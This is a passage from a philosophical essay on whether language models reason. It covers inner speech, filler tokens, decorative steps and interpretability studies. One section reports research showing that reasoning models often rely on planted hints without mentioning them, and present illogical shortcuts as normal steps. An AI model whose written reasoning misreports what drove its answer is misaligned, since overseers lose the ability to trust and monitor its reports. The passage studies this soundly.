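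Animal studies also make it hard to believe that combining shape and landmarks requires words. Ratliff and Newcombe cite studies in which chickens, pigeons, fish and monkeys used both together. Defenders of the language hypothesis have replied that animals in such experiments are heavily trained, but that doesn't explain why toddlers also succeeded when other researchers made the room four times as large. Language may help people who have to work out for themselves what is worth remembering, and the first premise requires only that. But the experiments no longer give much reason to accept Carruthers's stronger claim.

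### Reasoning without words

In a 2024 review in *Nature*, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson concluded that language "does not appear to be a prerequisite for complex thought" (quoted in Rothschild, *Language and Thought*, 2024). They cited people who can still reason despite severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage.

This is strong evidence against Plato's definition. It is much weaker evidence against the first premise, since people who can think without language may still use it most of the time. People who lose language as adults have also had decades in which it could shape their thinking, so their abilities do not show what a mind that never had language would be like. Losing language may also make some thinking harder. Buckner cites a 2021 study by Peter Langland-Hassan and colleagues in which people with aphasia could think in abstract categories,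 but took longer and made more mistakes. However, brain damage seldom affects only one ability, so the loss of language may not be the cause.

People who report little or no inner voice pose a similar problem. Buckner describes research by Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan in which such people did worse at judging rhymes and holding words in memory, but not significantly worse at switching between tasks or learning abstract categories. Buckner concludes that inner speech is one strategy among several, along with talking aloud, counting on fingers and picturing things. Some philosophers would question whether these people lack inner speech at all. Nikola Kompa defines it broadly enough to include unconscious thoughts with a grammatical structure. But on that definition, no one's report of lacking an inner voice could count against the first premise, and the premise would be much less interesting.

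A more serious objection is that inner speech is a report of thinking that is already finished. In Willem Levelt's influential theory of speech production, a speaker starts with a message that has a conceptual structure but no words, then finds the words. Ray Jackendoff, a linguist, holds that the voice in the head is only the sound attached to a thought, and that the thought itself is unconscious. Others hold that the real thinking happens in a language of thought, a system of sentence-like mental representations separate from any spoken language. Even Carruthers has argued that an inner sentence expresses a judgment but is not itself a judgment. In *Inner Speech*, Langland-Hassan and Vicente (2018) present it as a puzzle that inner speech seems to be a way of having thoughts, when we normally think of speech as expressing them.

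If Jackendoff is right about the woman multiplying 48 by 7, she did the calculation without words and then heard the results in inner speech. A chain of thought that resembled her inner speech would then be like a commentary on reasoning.

### What the sentences do

Wade Munroe answers this with an example from mental arithmetic. The woman must remember the "five" while she multiplies seven by four. According to the theory of working memory that Munroe adopts, she can hold only the sound of the word, by repeating it silently. She then has to interpret that sound as a number before she can add five to 28. So her inner speech and her understanding of it are both necessary steps in the calculation, at least when she does it this way.

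Keith Frankish makes a similar point about everyday decisions. In his example, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man invited to a party with colleagues asks himself what it will be like. The question triggers automatic processes, such as recalling earlier parties, and he tells himself that Henry will probably be there. That thought triggers another automatic process, which estimates how much effort it would take to put up with Henry. He concludes that he can't face it and won't go. By talking to himself, he breaks the problem into questions small enough for automatic processes to answer, so he doesn't have to work most of it out consciously.

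Both examples are compatible with Levelt's view, because each sentence may still begin as a wordless message. But a sentence can report one thought and also cause the next. A diary entry reports yesterday's decision, and reading it can change what its author does today. The first premise is therefore plausible if it means only that sentences are steps in some trains of thought. Much of the thinking between those sentences still happens without words.

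This modest version fits language models well. When the model in the earlier example worked out 15% of 80, it could use the 8 it had already written, much as the woman had her "five" ready when she reached the tens. The next forward pass had to turn the token back into something the network could calculate with, just as she had to interpret the sound. The forward passes correspond to Frankish's automatic processes, because they do the wordless processing between one piece of text and the next. Only experiments can show whether a particular model uses what it writes.

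In *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, Mann and Gregory count internal representations as inner speech if they are structured like language and an agent both produces them and has access to them. A chain of thought is structured like language, and the model that generates it also has access to it, because the software feeds each token back in. It isn't clearly internal, since the text exists outside the network and a person could edit it halfway through. But people also reason on paper, and someone could alter their notes. The requirement that an agent produce and access the representations is harder to meet.

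Mann and Gregory tested an OpenAI model from the period when ChatGPT appeared, which wrote no chain of thought before its answers. They asked it questions that a person would answer by first saying something silently. To find the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells", most people would run through the line until they reached "sleigh", but the model answered "bells". It correctly judged that "dog" rhymes with "log", but denied that "shorten" rhymes with the invented word "lorten". It explained that their vowels differed, but gave both vowels as "o". Mann and Gregory called the evidence mixed at best and remained very reluctant to credit the model with inner speech.

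A reasoning model could write out the line of the song before answering, and anyone with access to its chain of thought could read it instead of guessing from the answers whether there were any intermediate words. But the written words wouldn't remove Mann and Gregory's main doubt, that a sufficiently good text predictor can imitate the linguistic signs of a mind without having one.

### Why language might make reasoning easier

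The second premise would be more convincing if there were some reason to expect sentences to help a machine reason. The philosopher Rothschild offers one, starting with a comparison of AI systems as they were in 2024. Systems trained extensively on natural language were good at domain-general reasoning, which means drawing good inferences across many subjects and combining information from several of them in one inference. Other systems were excellent at narrow tasks such as recognizing faces or playing go, but a game-playing program needed hundreds of hours of practice on each new video game. No system that had learned from video alone could continue a clip in a way that showed a general grasp of physics, causes and people's aims.

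He attributes the difference to how much language leaves out. Thirty seconds of video at the quality of a very poor video call take up about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" needs roughly 200 bits, and a 15-second video of the theft would need about 12 million, or some 60,000 times as many. The video contains more information, such as what the thief looked like and how he broke the lock, but the owner doesn't need any of that to infer that she will have to walk home.

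Language also makes prediction easier by limiting the options. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 candidates for the next one, while even a tiny picture of 100 by 100 black or white dots could take any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms (about 10³⁰¹⁰). Rothschild notes that how the probabilities are spread over the options matters more than the number of options, and that language has an advantage here too because it is very predictable. Chess notation is also compact, but it can describe only chess, whereas language can describe almost anything.

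The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that compression is useful for talking but not for thinking, because speech is slow while the parts of one brain can exchange huge amounts of information quickly. Rothschild replies that Pinker considers only how hard it is to move information, and that irrelevant detail also makes it harder to draw conclusions from a thought.

He first made this argument in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model in preview. In a note to the lightly edited version of May 2026, he says that he would need to discuss reasoning models and "world models", such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, if he were writing the chapter now. He does not think they would significantly change his basic argument, and he says that reasoning models support it. He doesn't explain how, but the likely connection is that these models use language for their intermediate results as well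 as learning from it. On his account, a compact medium should make each further step easier.

The argument offers only limited support for the second premise. Rothschild explicitly uses "reason" in a mechanical sense, in which a system reasons if it produces reasonable conclusions. He leaves aside whether it has the mental states that philosophers have required, so his argument cannot satisfy Boghossian or Broome. Compression also cannot distinguish a chain of thought from an immediate answer, because both use the same compact language. Compression explains why sentences would be a good medium for reasoning in steps, but not whether any reasoning takes place in a model's steps.

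Rothschild acknowledges a further difference, which is that language models receive the abstractions of language ready-made. When Ana walked up to the shop, she saw a whole street and had to pick out the unlit window as what mattered. A model that reads "the light is off" starts after a person has made that selection. If Ana used inner speech, she could also look around for the next fact. What new information a model can get during its chain of thought depends on the system around it.

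### A faculty or a whole mind

Buckner thinks the comparison with inner speech is good but draws a different conclusion from it. He suggests treating a language model as a narrow model of the human language faculty, which is one component of a mind, alongside others such as perception, memory and imagination. A larger artificial system could use the language model for its inner speech. The woman multiplying 48 by 7 uses her language faculty, but she is the one who multiplies. In the same way, a chain of thought could serve as inner speech without the language model being the reasoner. If Buckner is right, the argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises.

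He gives the example of a Google robot that its designers called an inner monologue agent. In a simulation, it was asked to move blocks into bowls of a different color. One component described the scene in words, a language model planned the actions, and another component reported whether each action had succeeded, all adding to the same text. In another test, the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and gave the system a hint about why the attempt had failed. The language model then proposed finding a lighter block. The sentences connected separate systems, as Carruthers supposed they do in people.

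On its own, a "pure" language model, by which Buckner means one trained only to predict text, lacks most of what guides a person's choice of words. He lists six missing things:

- memories of its own past that carry over from one conversation to the next;
- stable senses that give it a single perspective on the world;
- consistent goals or desires that it pursues over the long term;
- a visual and spatial imagination in which to try out possibilities it has never met;
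- bodily emotional reactions to what it reads and writes;
- executive functions, which keep a plan with many steps on course.

Without these, he argues, a model imitates stable behavior only as long as its prompt keeps that behavior stable. It may answer an insult with an angry retort, but if someone deletes the insult from the prompt, the model keeps no trace of the quarrel. Buckner says this description fits models such as GPT-3 but perhaps not their more recent modifications. Reasoning models are not pure in his sense, since their developers also train them by reward, and some items on his list fit current models better than others.

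The last item has changed the most. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved only 7.3% of a set of these puzzles unaided. Researchers then added a program that had the model propose and evaluate partial calculations, kept up to five of them, and dropped those that could not lead to 24. The combined system solved 74%. The outside program supplied the executive function, but reasoning models have since learned to do part of this job in their own chains of thought.

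Perception and memory have changed less than it may seem. GPT-4 could already take images as input, but processing pictures that users happen to supply does not give a system one continuous point of view. Developers can also add a memory by saving notes from one conversation and inserting them into the next. These notes influence the model in the same way as any other text in its prompt, and deleting them still erases the memory.

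It is less clear whether the differences in goals and imagination still hold. Buckner describes experimental agents that set their own goals in a simulated kitchen, such as cooking two orange ingredients, but setting a goal is not obviously the same as wanting something. A model's ability to solve a spatial problem does not show whether it pictured the solution or found it some other way. The difference in bodily emotions still holds in full, because a language model has no body.

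Some items on the list are unnecessary for reasoning, since a man with severe amnesia and no feelings about geometry can still follow a short proof. Stability matters more. Buckner observes that a language model told repeatedly that it is wrong will often switch back and forth between firm but contradictory statements. A model that gives way to any pressure, whatever the arguments, may lack the stable answer that Broome's account requires. Researchers can test this on each new model by objecting to its correct answers and seeing whether it keeps them.

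The aphasia evidence also creates a difficulty for Buckner's comparison. He cites Fedorenko and her colleagues to support the idea that language is only one component of human intelligence, and he accepts that most human reasoning probably happens outside it. But if a language model were only a language faculty, it should not be able to prove difficult theorems, and by 2026 mathematicians were checking proofs by such models and finding them correct. Training may have produced more in the network than a language faculty, including ways of reasoning that do not depend on writing anything down, which would make the model more like a whole mind than Buckner allows. Or the model may rely on written sentences for its reasoning far more than a person relies on inner speech.

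## Whether the written chain produces the answer

When a reasoning model works out 15% of 80, it writes that 10% of 80 is 8, that half of 8 is 4, and that the answer is therefore 12. The claim that these lines produce the answer can mean three different things. The first is that writing them gives the model more computation, because every token requires another forward pass. The second is that their content affects the answer, so changing the 8 to a 9 would tend to change the 12. The third is that the lines are faithful, meaning that they describe how the model actually got to 12.

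One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model that did just as well after writing a row of dots would be benefiting only from the extra computation. A model might also have a private code in which "apple" meant 8. Changing the word would then change the answer, but a reader would not know what the word stood for. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens read as English. Finally, a model could settle on 12 in its first pass and then accurately describe how it did so. The description would be faithful even though it had no part in producing the answer.

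### A game of cups

A ball is under the left of three cups. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right, then the left and right, then the left and middle again. A player writes down where the ball is after each swap: middle, right, left, middle. Each note requires only the previous note and the next swap.

A player without notes has to get the answer from the whole list of swaps. One way is to combine them in pairs. Together, the first two swaps move a ball on the left to the right, a ball in the middle to the left, and a ball on the right to the middle. The last two have the same effect. So the ball goes from left to right and then from right to the middle. The player can combine both pairs at the same time, so this takes two rounds instead of four. Eight swaps would take three rounds, and a thousand would take ten.

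A transformer that answers immediately is like the player without notes. Each layer can do a great deal of work in parallel, but the number of layers doesn't grow with the list, so for a long enough list this method needs more rounds than the network has layers. The three-cup game only illustrates the limit, because mathematical shortcuts exist for so few cups. Complexity theorists expect that no fixed number of layers is enough for harder problems of the same kind, but nobody has proved it.

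Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how far writing removes this limit depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length, n.

| Steps the model may write | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a fixed number of highly parallel rounds can solve (a class called TC⁰) |
| About log n | At most slightly more (nothing beyond L, the problems that need very little memory) |
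| About n | Among other things, anything a finite-state machine can do, such as following the cups |
| Any power of n | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For a list of a thousand swaps, ten notes would barely help, but a thousand would be enough. To prove the more powerful cases, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The transformer uses attention to look up what it needs in the earlier tokens.

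The proofs rely on an idealized form of attention and on standard but unproved conjectures. They show only that suitable weights exist, and training might never produce them. The experiments in *Think Fast* (2026) are closer to practice. Accuracy without a chain of thought tended to be lower on problems where OpenAI's o3-mini wrote more reasoning tokens, with a rank correlation of about −0.7.

A model can also use extra computation to make repeated attempts at a problem without writing a long chain. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared this approach with single attempts that included a full chain, using an automatic checker to pick out any correct result from the repeated attempts. On MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, the single attempts solved 34.8% and used about 744,000 tokens in all, while the repeated attempts solved 36.4% with about 190,000.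 But the model still had to write out each proof, so it had some room to work in steps even without a chain.

### Rows of dots

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether a model could use the extra computation if the intermediate tokens meant nothing. They gave small transformers a puzzle called 3SUM. The model must say whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries and keeping only the last digit of each sum. For the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three numbers add up to 10, and so do their second digits.

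The models had only four layers and trained on ten million examples. On lists of twelve three-digit entries, a model that had to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, which was close to guessing, while one that could first write a row of dots was right 100% of the time. Pfau and colleagues suggest that the network could add up one pair of entries at each dot, and the next layer could check whether any third entry completes the sum. More dots would then let the network examine more pairs at once.

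The same trick would not work for a long game of cups. When a player writes "middle", the result of one step becomes the input to the next. A transformer's written token likewise carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result back. Later tokens can still use attention to read the vectors at the dots, but only within the network's fixed number of layers. Even with a polynomial number of dots, a transformer stays within TC⁰.

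Training the models to use the dots was also difficult. When Pfau and colleagues trained them on dots alone, with lists of fourteen entries, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than with no dots. The models learned to use the dots only if their training also included written solutions whose parts could be worked out in parallel. Earlier tests on two commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, had found no benefit from filler on ordinary questions.

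Larger models have since started to benefit from filler without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted filler between the question and DeepSeek V3's answer. The model's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Counting sequences worked about as well as dots. The researchers also tested Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, with its usual chain suppressed, and filler raised its accuracy on the equations from 31% to 46%.

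Researchers tested whether the model used the filler dots by taking the vectors it stored at the dots while solving one system of equations and copying them into its run on another. This changed the answer about 35% of the time, so the model was using the dots to some extent. The new answer was usually wrong and only occasionally the answer to the system the vectors came from. The pattern of activity looked more like an ordinary single pass spread over several positions than like a written derivation, which fits the theory that filler allows more parallel computation but not more sequential steps.

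### Traces from the wrong maze

These experiments show that a model can sometimes manage without meaningful text, but not whether a model that has learned to write meaningful text uses the text's meaning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University addressed this question in *Beyond Semantics* by training models on incorrect intermediate steps.

The researchers trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, using half a million mazes. A*, a standard search algorithm, solves such mazes by exploring promising squares first, and it can print a record of every square it considers. Some models saw only the maze and the correct path. Others also saw the A* record for that maze. The rest saw the maze with a record from a different maze, followed by the correct path for the original maze.

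On new mazes of the same type, the models trained on paths alone found a correct path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for those trained with correct records and 83.3% for those trained with swapped records. In another series of tests, on cave-like layouts unlike those in the training data, the model trained on correct records solved 62.1% and the one trained on swapped records solved 95.4%. Yet none of the records that the swapped-record model wrote was a valid search of the maze it was given. Training on a mix of correct and swapped records produced worse performance than training on either alone, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the records' consistency matters more than their meaning.

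This result rules out the idea that training on intermediate text helps only by teaching the model a correct procedure. It is weaker evidence about what a model does with correct text. The swapped-record model probably learned to ignore the maze information in its trace, because that information was always irrelevant during training. A model trained on correct records could have learned to rely on it. Testing this would require changing that model's trace while it solves a maze and checking whether its path changes.

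Valmeekam and colleagues have evidence that traces and answers can diverge in the models trained on correct traces. In a separate experiment with a smaller training set, 87.9% of correct paths followed a fully valid trace when the mazes were about as hard as those in training. This fell to 51.8% on the hardest mazes, which needed longer searches than any in the training data. But they count a trace as invalid if it contains even one illegal step in thousands of tokens, and a person can also make a mistake in her notes and recover. The drop is good evidence that the models hadn't fully learned A*, but it doesn't show that the rest of the trace was useless. The models were also small and trained only on mazes, although the researchers report largely consistent results from a pretrained model with eight billion parameters.

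### Steps that make no difference

Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, made changes of the kind missing from the maze study, and they did so in full-sized reasoning models. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step of a chain affects the final answer. They cut the chain off after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability that the model gives to the answer it reached with the full chain. Then they slightly change the numbers in the step and measure again. They make the same comparison after also changing the numbers in all the earlier steps, in case those steps already contain enough information to fix the answer. The step's score is the average size of the two differences:

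score(s) = ½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| )

Here y is the original answer, s is the step, C is the earlier steps, and s′ and C′ are the altered versions. Suppose the original answer is "12", and altering a step lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0.80 when the earlier steps are intact and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they are altered too. The differences are 0.10 and 0.30, so the step scores 0.20.

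Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some decorative steps looked like checks. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer. In another, the model used the check and reached the right answer.

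Many steps with tiny effects could add up to a large one, so Zhao and colleagues also tested removing steps together. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but removing high-scoring steps quickly damaged it. A more serious problem is that a step the finished chain doesn't need may still have helped the model while it was writing. A mathematician can delete two failed attempts from her notes without harming the proof, even though the failures led her to the method that worked. Zhao and colleagues partly answer this by training a smaller model on chains with the low-scoring half removed. On MATH, its average chain shrank from 732 tokens to 488 while accuracy stayed at 88%, which suggests that many of the steps were unnecessary, at least on problems of this difficulty.

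The finding also means that between 40% and 70% of the steps had some measurable effect, and a few had a large one. So the content of a chain does matter, but the steps that matter are mixed in with those that don't, and a reader can't tell them apart by how thoughtful they sound.

### Whether to call it thinking

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State, which ran the maze experiments, thinks people should stop calling this text "thinking". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that the intermediate tokens improve performance but object to treating them as evidence of how the model reached its answer. In one of their studies, people who saw a model's trace, or a summary of it, were more likely to trust the answer whether or not it was correct. The group also points out that DeepSeek's first version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its chains, and that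 retraining it to write readable English made its answers less accurate. The group argues that if the tokens are there to help the model, developers should not make them look human.

Their best-known example is the "aha" that DeepSeek reported in R1's chains. When a person says "aha", something has usually just changed in her mind. Kambhampati and colleagues say that a model has no such internal state, and that after "aha" its next forward pass differs only by one extra token. This goes too far, because a model's vectors at earlier tokens remain available to later ones. Brauer and colleagues copied vectors in an experiment and showed that they can carry results that are nowhere in the text. An "aha" could follow a real change in those vectors, though Kambhampati and colleagues are right that the word alone is no evidence of one.

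Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, takes the opposite view, though he was not replying to the position paper. Speaking to Quanta Magazine, he dismissed the previous summer's critical papers and said that Apple's results were wrong. He attributed those results to a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have it. He said of the system that solved the unit distance problem that "the model is reasoning like a human would."

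Apple's puzzles tested how well models performed, so even if Bubeck is right about them, a newer model could solve every one and still write steps that don't affect its answers. The unit distance proof doesn't resolve the question either, because the chain of thought that OpenAI released with it was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with another model's help. Outsiders can't use it to measure which of the original steps affected the result. The studies by Valmeekam, Zhao and their colleagues used models whose full text researchers could read and alter, and their results may not carry over to the most capable systems. Neither side can currently show publicly whether the model behind the proof relied on the steps it wrote.

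### Longer chains and slower people

Kambhampati and colleagues also object to treating a long chain as a sign of hard thinking, but cognitive scientists have some evidence that it is one. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda and colleagues compared the length of models' chains with the time people took on the same problems. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that the two correlated on seven kinds of task, including arithmetic, syllogisms and abstract analogies, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

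Wordier questions take people longer to read, so part of such a match could reflect reading time rather than reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this on problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Question length correlated with people's response times at 0.67. After controlling for question length, the chains of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, were still longer on the problems that took people more time.

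Chain length doesn't always match difficulty. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 items in tasks about invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more on the items that slowed people down, but the results as a whole did not support a general correspondence between chain length and human effort. In the maze experiments, the rank correlation between the length of a model's trace and the length of the A* search was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on an unfamiliar type. A model trained on complex mazes also often wrote extremely long traces for a grid with no walls around the start and goal, which A* solves almost at once. In these small models, trace length seems to reflect how closely a maze resembles the training data more than how difficult it is.

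Even a strong correlation would not show that people and models solve the problems the same way. One person can multiply by the school method and another by repeated addition, and both will take longer with bigger numbers. De Varda and colleagues don't claim that the text is an accurate report. In the title of a letter replying to one critic, listed in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), they write that reasoning traces "need not be faithful" to account for the effort of human thinking. Their result is about how much computation a problem requires. To learn whether the text is true, researchers need cases where they already know what influenced the answer.

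### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can create such cases by planting a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding a note that suggests C, and this time the model answers C. If this happens far more often than chance, the hint is influencing the answers. A faithful chain of thought should mention the hint, so one that argues for C from the facts of the question alone is unfaithful.

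In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models in this way. According to Brauer and colleagues, the models often failed to mention hints they had relied on. In some settings they mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, though in others the rate was substantially higher. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful chains. The reward usually depends on the answer, so a chain that omits the hint gets the same reward as one that mentions it.

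*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, and checked the chain of thought and the final answer separately. A misleading hint influenced the model in 10,506 cases.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| Only in the final answer | 0.5% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

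The chains therefore mentioned the hint in nearly 88% of cases, far more often than in the worst settings of Anthropic's test. This doesn't show that models have become more honest, because the two studies used different models and may not have used comparable hints. But the later result makes it hard to argue that chains of thought generally omit what influenced the answer. The final answers in the later study were much less informative. Outsiders can't run the same test on the leading closed models because their developers don't publish the raw chains.

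Planted hints are artificial, and mentioning a hint is easier than giving a full account of how an answer came about. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful chains without planting hints. Its findings include mathematical solutions in which a model took a plainly illogical shortcut and presented it as a normal step. When the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet such solutions in a separate session, it labeled a step as clearly illogical in all 13 confirmed cases. They took this as a sign that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. However, the same procedure also produced 40 false alarms in a set of 69 questions, which weakens the evidence because a model that flags most solutions will catch nearly all the bad ones.

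### People who misreport their reasons

People also give false accounts of their reasons, often sincerely. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

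People can even give reasons for a choice they did not make, as experiments on what psychologists call choice blindness show. In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues, people looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most failed to notice the switch, and some explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

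People can reason even though they sometimes give false accounts of their reasons, so a false account from a model doesn't show that it can't reason. A model that omits a hint's influence from its explanation might still have made an inference, as Siegel's account allows, but the comparison with people provides no evidence that it did.

The comparison also has limits, because the people in these experiments explained a choice after making it, whereas a model writes its chain before the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues draw this distinction too, citing Nisbett and Wilson on explanations after the fact but criticizing what the model writes beforehand. Written working is a better human comparison. If a woman were multiplying 48 by 7 and someone changed the carried 5 in her notes to a 6, she would probably get 346 instead of 336. Her mistakes about why she likes a pair of stockings are no reason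 to think that she ignores her own arithmetic. A model that writes out a correct check and then disregards it is doing something that neither experiment found in people.

The two cases also differ in the evidence for reasoning. Nobody's belief that people reason depends mainly on people's explanations of their own choices, so the shoppers' mistakes don't weaken it. But the chain of thought is what made many observers think that models had begun to reason, so once they doubt it, they need other evidence. That evidence is easier to get from models than from shoppers. Researchers can give a model the same question again with the hint removed, change a single number in its working, or copy its vectors from one problem to another, all without relying on the model's own account of how it reached an answer.

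## Reasoning steps inside the network that are never written out

If a model can ignore its own written steps, some of the work behind its answers must happen in the vectors that pass through its layers. The language-of-thought hypothesis is a similar claim about people, and its best-known version is in Jerry Fodor's 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. According to Fodor, reasoning operates on mental representations that have parts and a structure, as sentences do, and a thinker doesn't have to put any of them into words. If he is right about people, a model that answers without writing anything first might still have reasoned.

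### Thoughts with parts

Fodor holds that the thought that Jerry loves Paul has a part for Jerry, a part for Paul and a part for loving, and that their arrangement determines who loves whom. Reasoning can then depend on how the parts are arranged, whatever they are about, so Ana's rule about the shop and the light would work just as well for an infection and a fever.

The hypothesis also explains what philosophers call systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. If thoughts have parts, anyone who can think the first already has everything needed to think the second. Without that structure, thoughts would be like entries in a phrase book, and a person might well have one without the other.

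In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against neural networks. A conventional program manipulates separate symbols according to rules, while a network spreads information over many units and learns statistical regularities. As Millière and Buckner present the dilemma, networks either fail to capture systematicity or capture it by merely implementing a classical symbolic system. The second outcome was meant to count against networks as a rival theory of the mind. But it would support the view that LLMs reason, because a network that implemented a language of thought would have what Fodor believed reasoning needs.

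Researchers have tested for the first outcome by keeping certain combinations out of a model's training data. For example, a word might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. Standard transformers handle this almost perfectly, but in a 2022 study they failed almost completely on sentence structures they had never seen, such as deeper nesting of phrases. Other researchers later blamed superficial quirks of the benchmark, and transformers did significantly better once those were removed. LLMs of that period also had odd gaps, such as the "reversal curse" mentioned in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026), in which a model handles "A is B" but not "B is A".

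So these networks were systematic in some ways and not in others. Even successes are hard to interpret outside such controlled tests, because an LLM's training data may have included a similar sentence. Researchers have to examine the model's internal computation to find out whether it put the answer together from parts.

### What makes a state a representation

Many states in a network correlate with things in the world, so correlation alone doesn't show that a particular state represents Texas. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that theories of representation have converged on. The state must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information to guide what it does.

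Probes test whether a network's internal vectors contain particular information. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board. It learned to propose legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to predict, from the network's vectors alone, whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

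Goldstein and Levinstein explain why decoding the board with a probe isn't enough to show that the network represents it. The vectors might record only the list of moves, and the probe could have learned the rules during its own training and worked out the position itself. Interventions rule this out. When researchers edited the vectors to "flip" a square, the network switched to moves that would be legal on the altered board, which shows that it was using the information the probes had found.

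A representation must also be able to be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to a bee. A theory of representation has to explain why responding to the bee is a mistake, since the state might simply mean "fly or bee". Theories usually appeal to the state's function, which is what evolution or learning selected it to do. Given a function, researchers can look for misrepresentations inside a language model. If the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, they can check whether a probe reads "plural" from its vectors at that moment. If correcting the vectors also corrects the verb, the model had probably misrepresented the subject.

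### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for an unwritten reasoning step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first. The model might have done something similar, or it might have memorized a sentence like this one.

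Single neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that imitates the original but uses 30 million "features" in place of its neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them respond to one recognizable concept. The researchers labeled features by examining the passages that activate them. For the Dallas prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature promoted the others and the final word, dropped the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand.

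The resulting graph has two main branches. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate features that push the model toward naming a capital. The two branches meet at features that promote "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

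| Change inside the model | What the model then says |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

In the last test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, noted which California features became active, and put those into the original run. The prompt still said Dallas, but the model named the capital of California. This is good evidence that the Texas features meet both conditions for representation: they carry the information that the state is Texas, and the next step uses it.

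The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model therefore used the direct and two-step routes at once, and both favored Austin.

Each step on the longer route may be only the recall of a stored fact, and the second could be little more than a lookup in a table of states and their capitals. But a person who answers this question also recalls two facts, and it is a two-step problem because the result of the first recall determines the second. The swap shows that this dependence exists in the model, but not that the model takes one fact to support another, as Boghossian would require.

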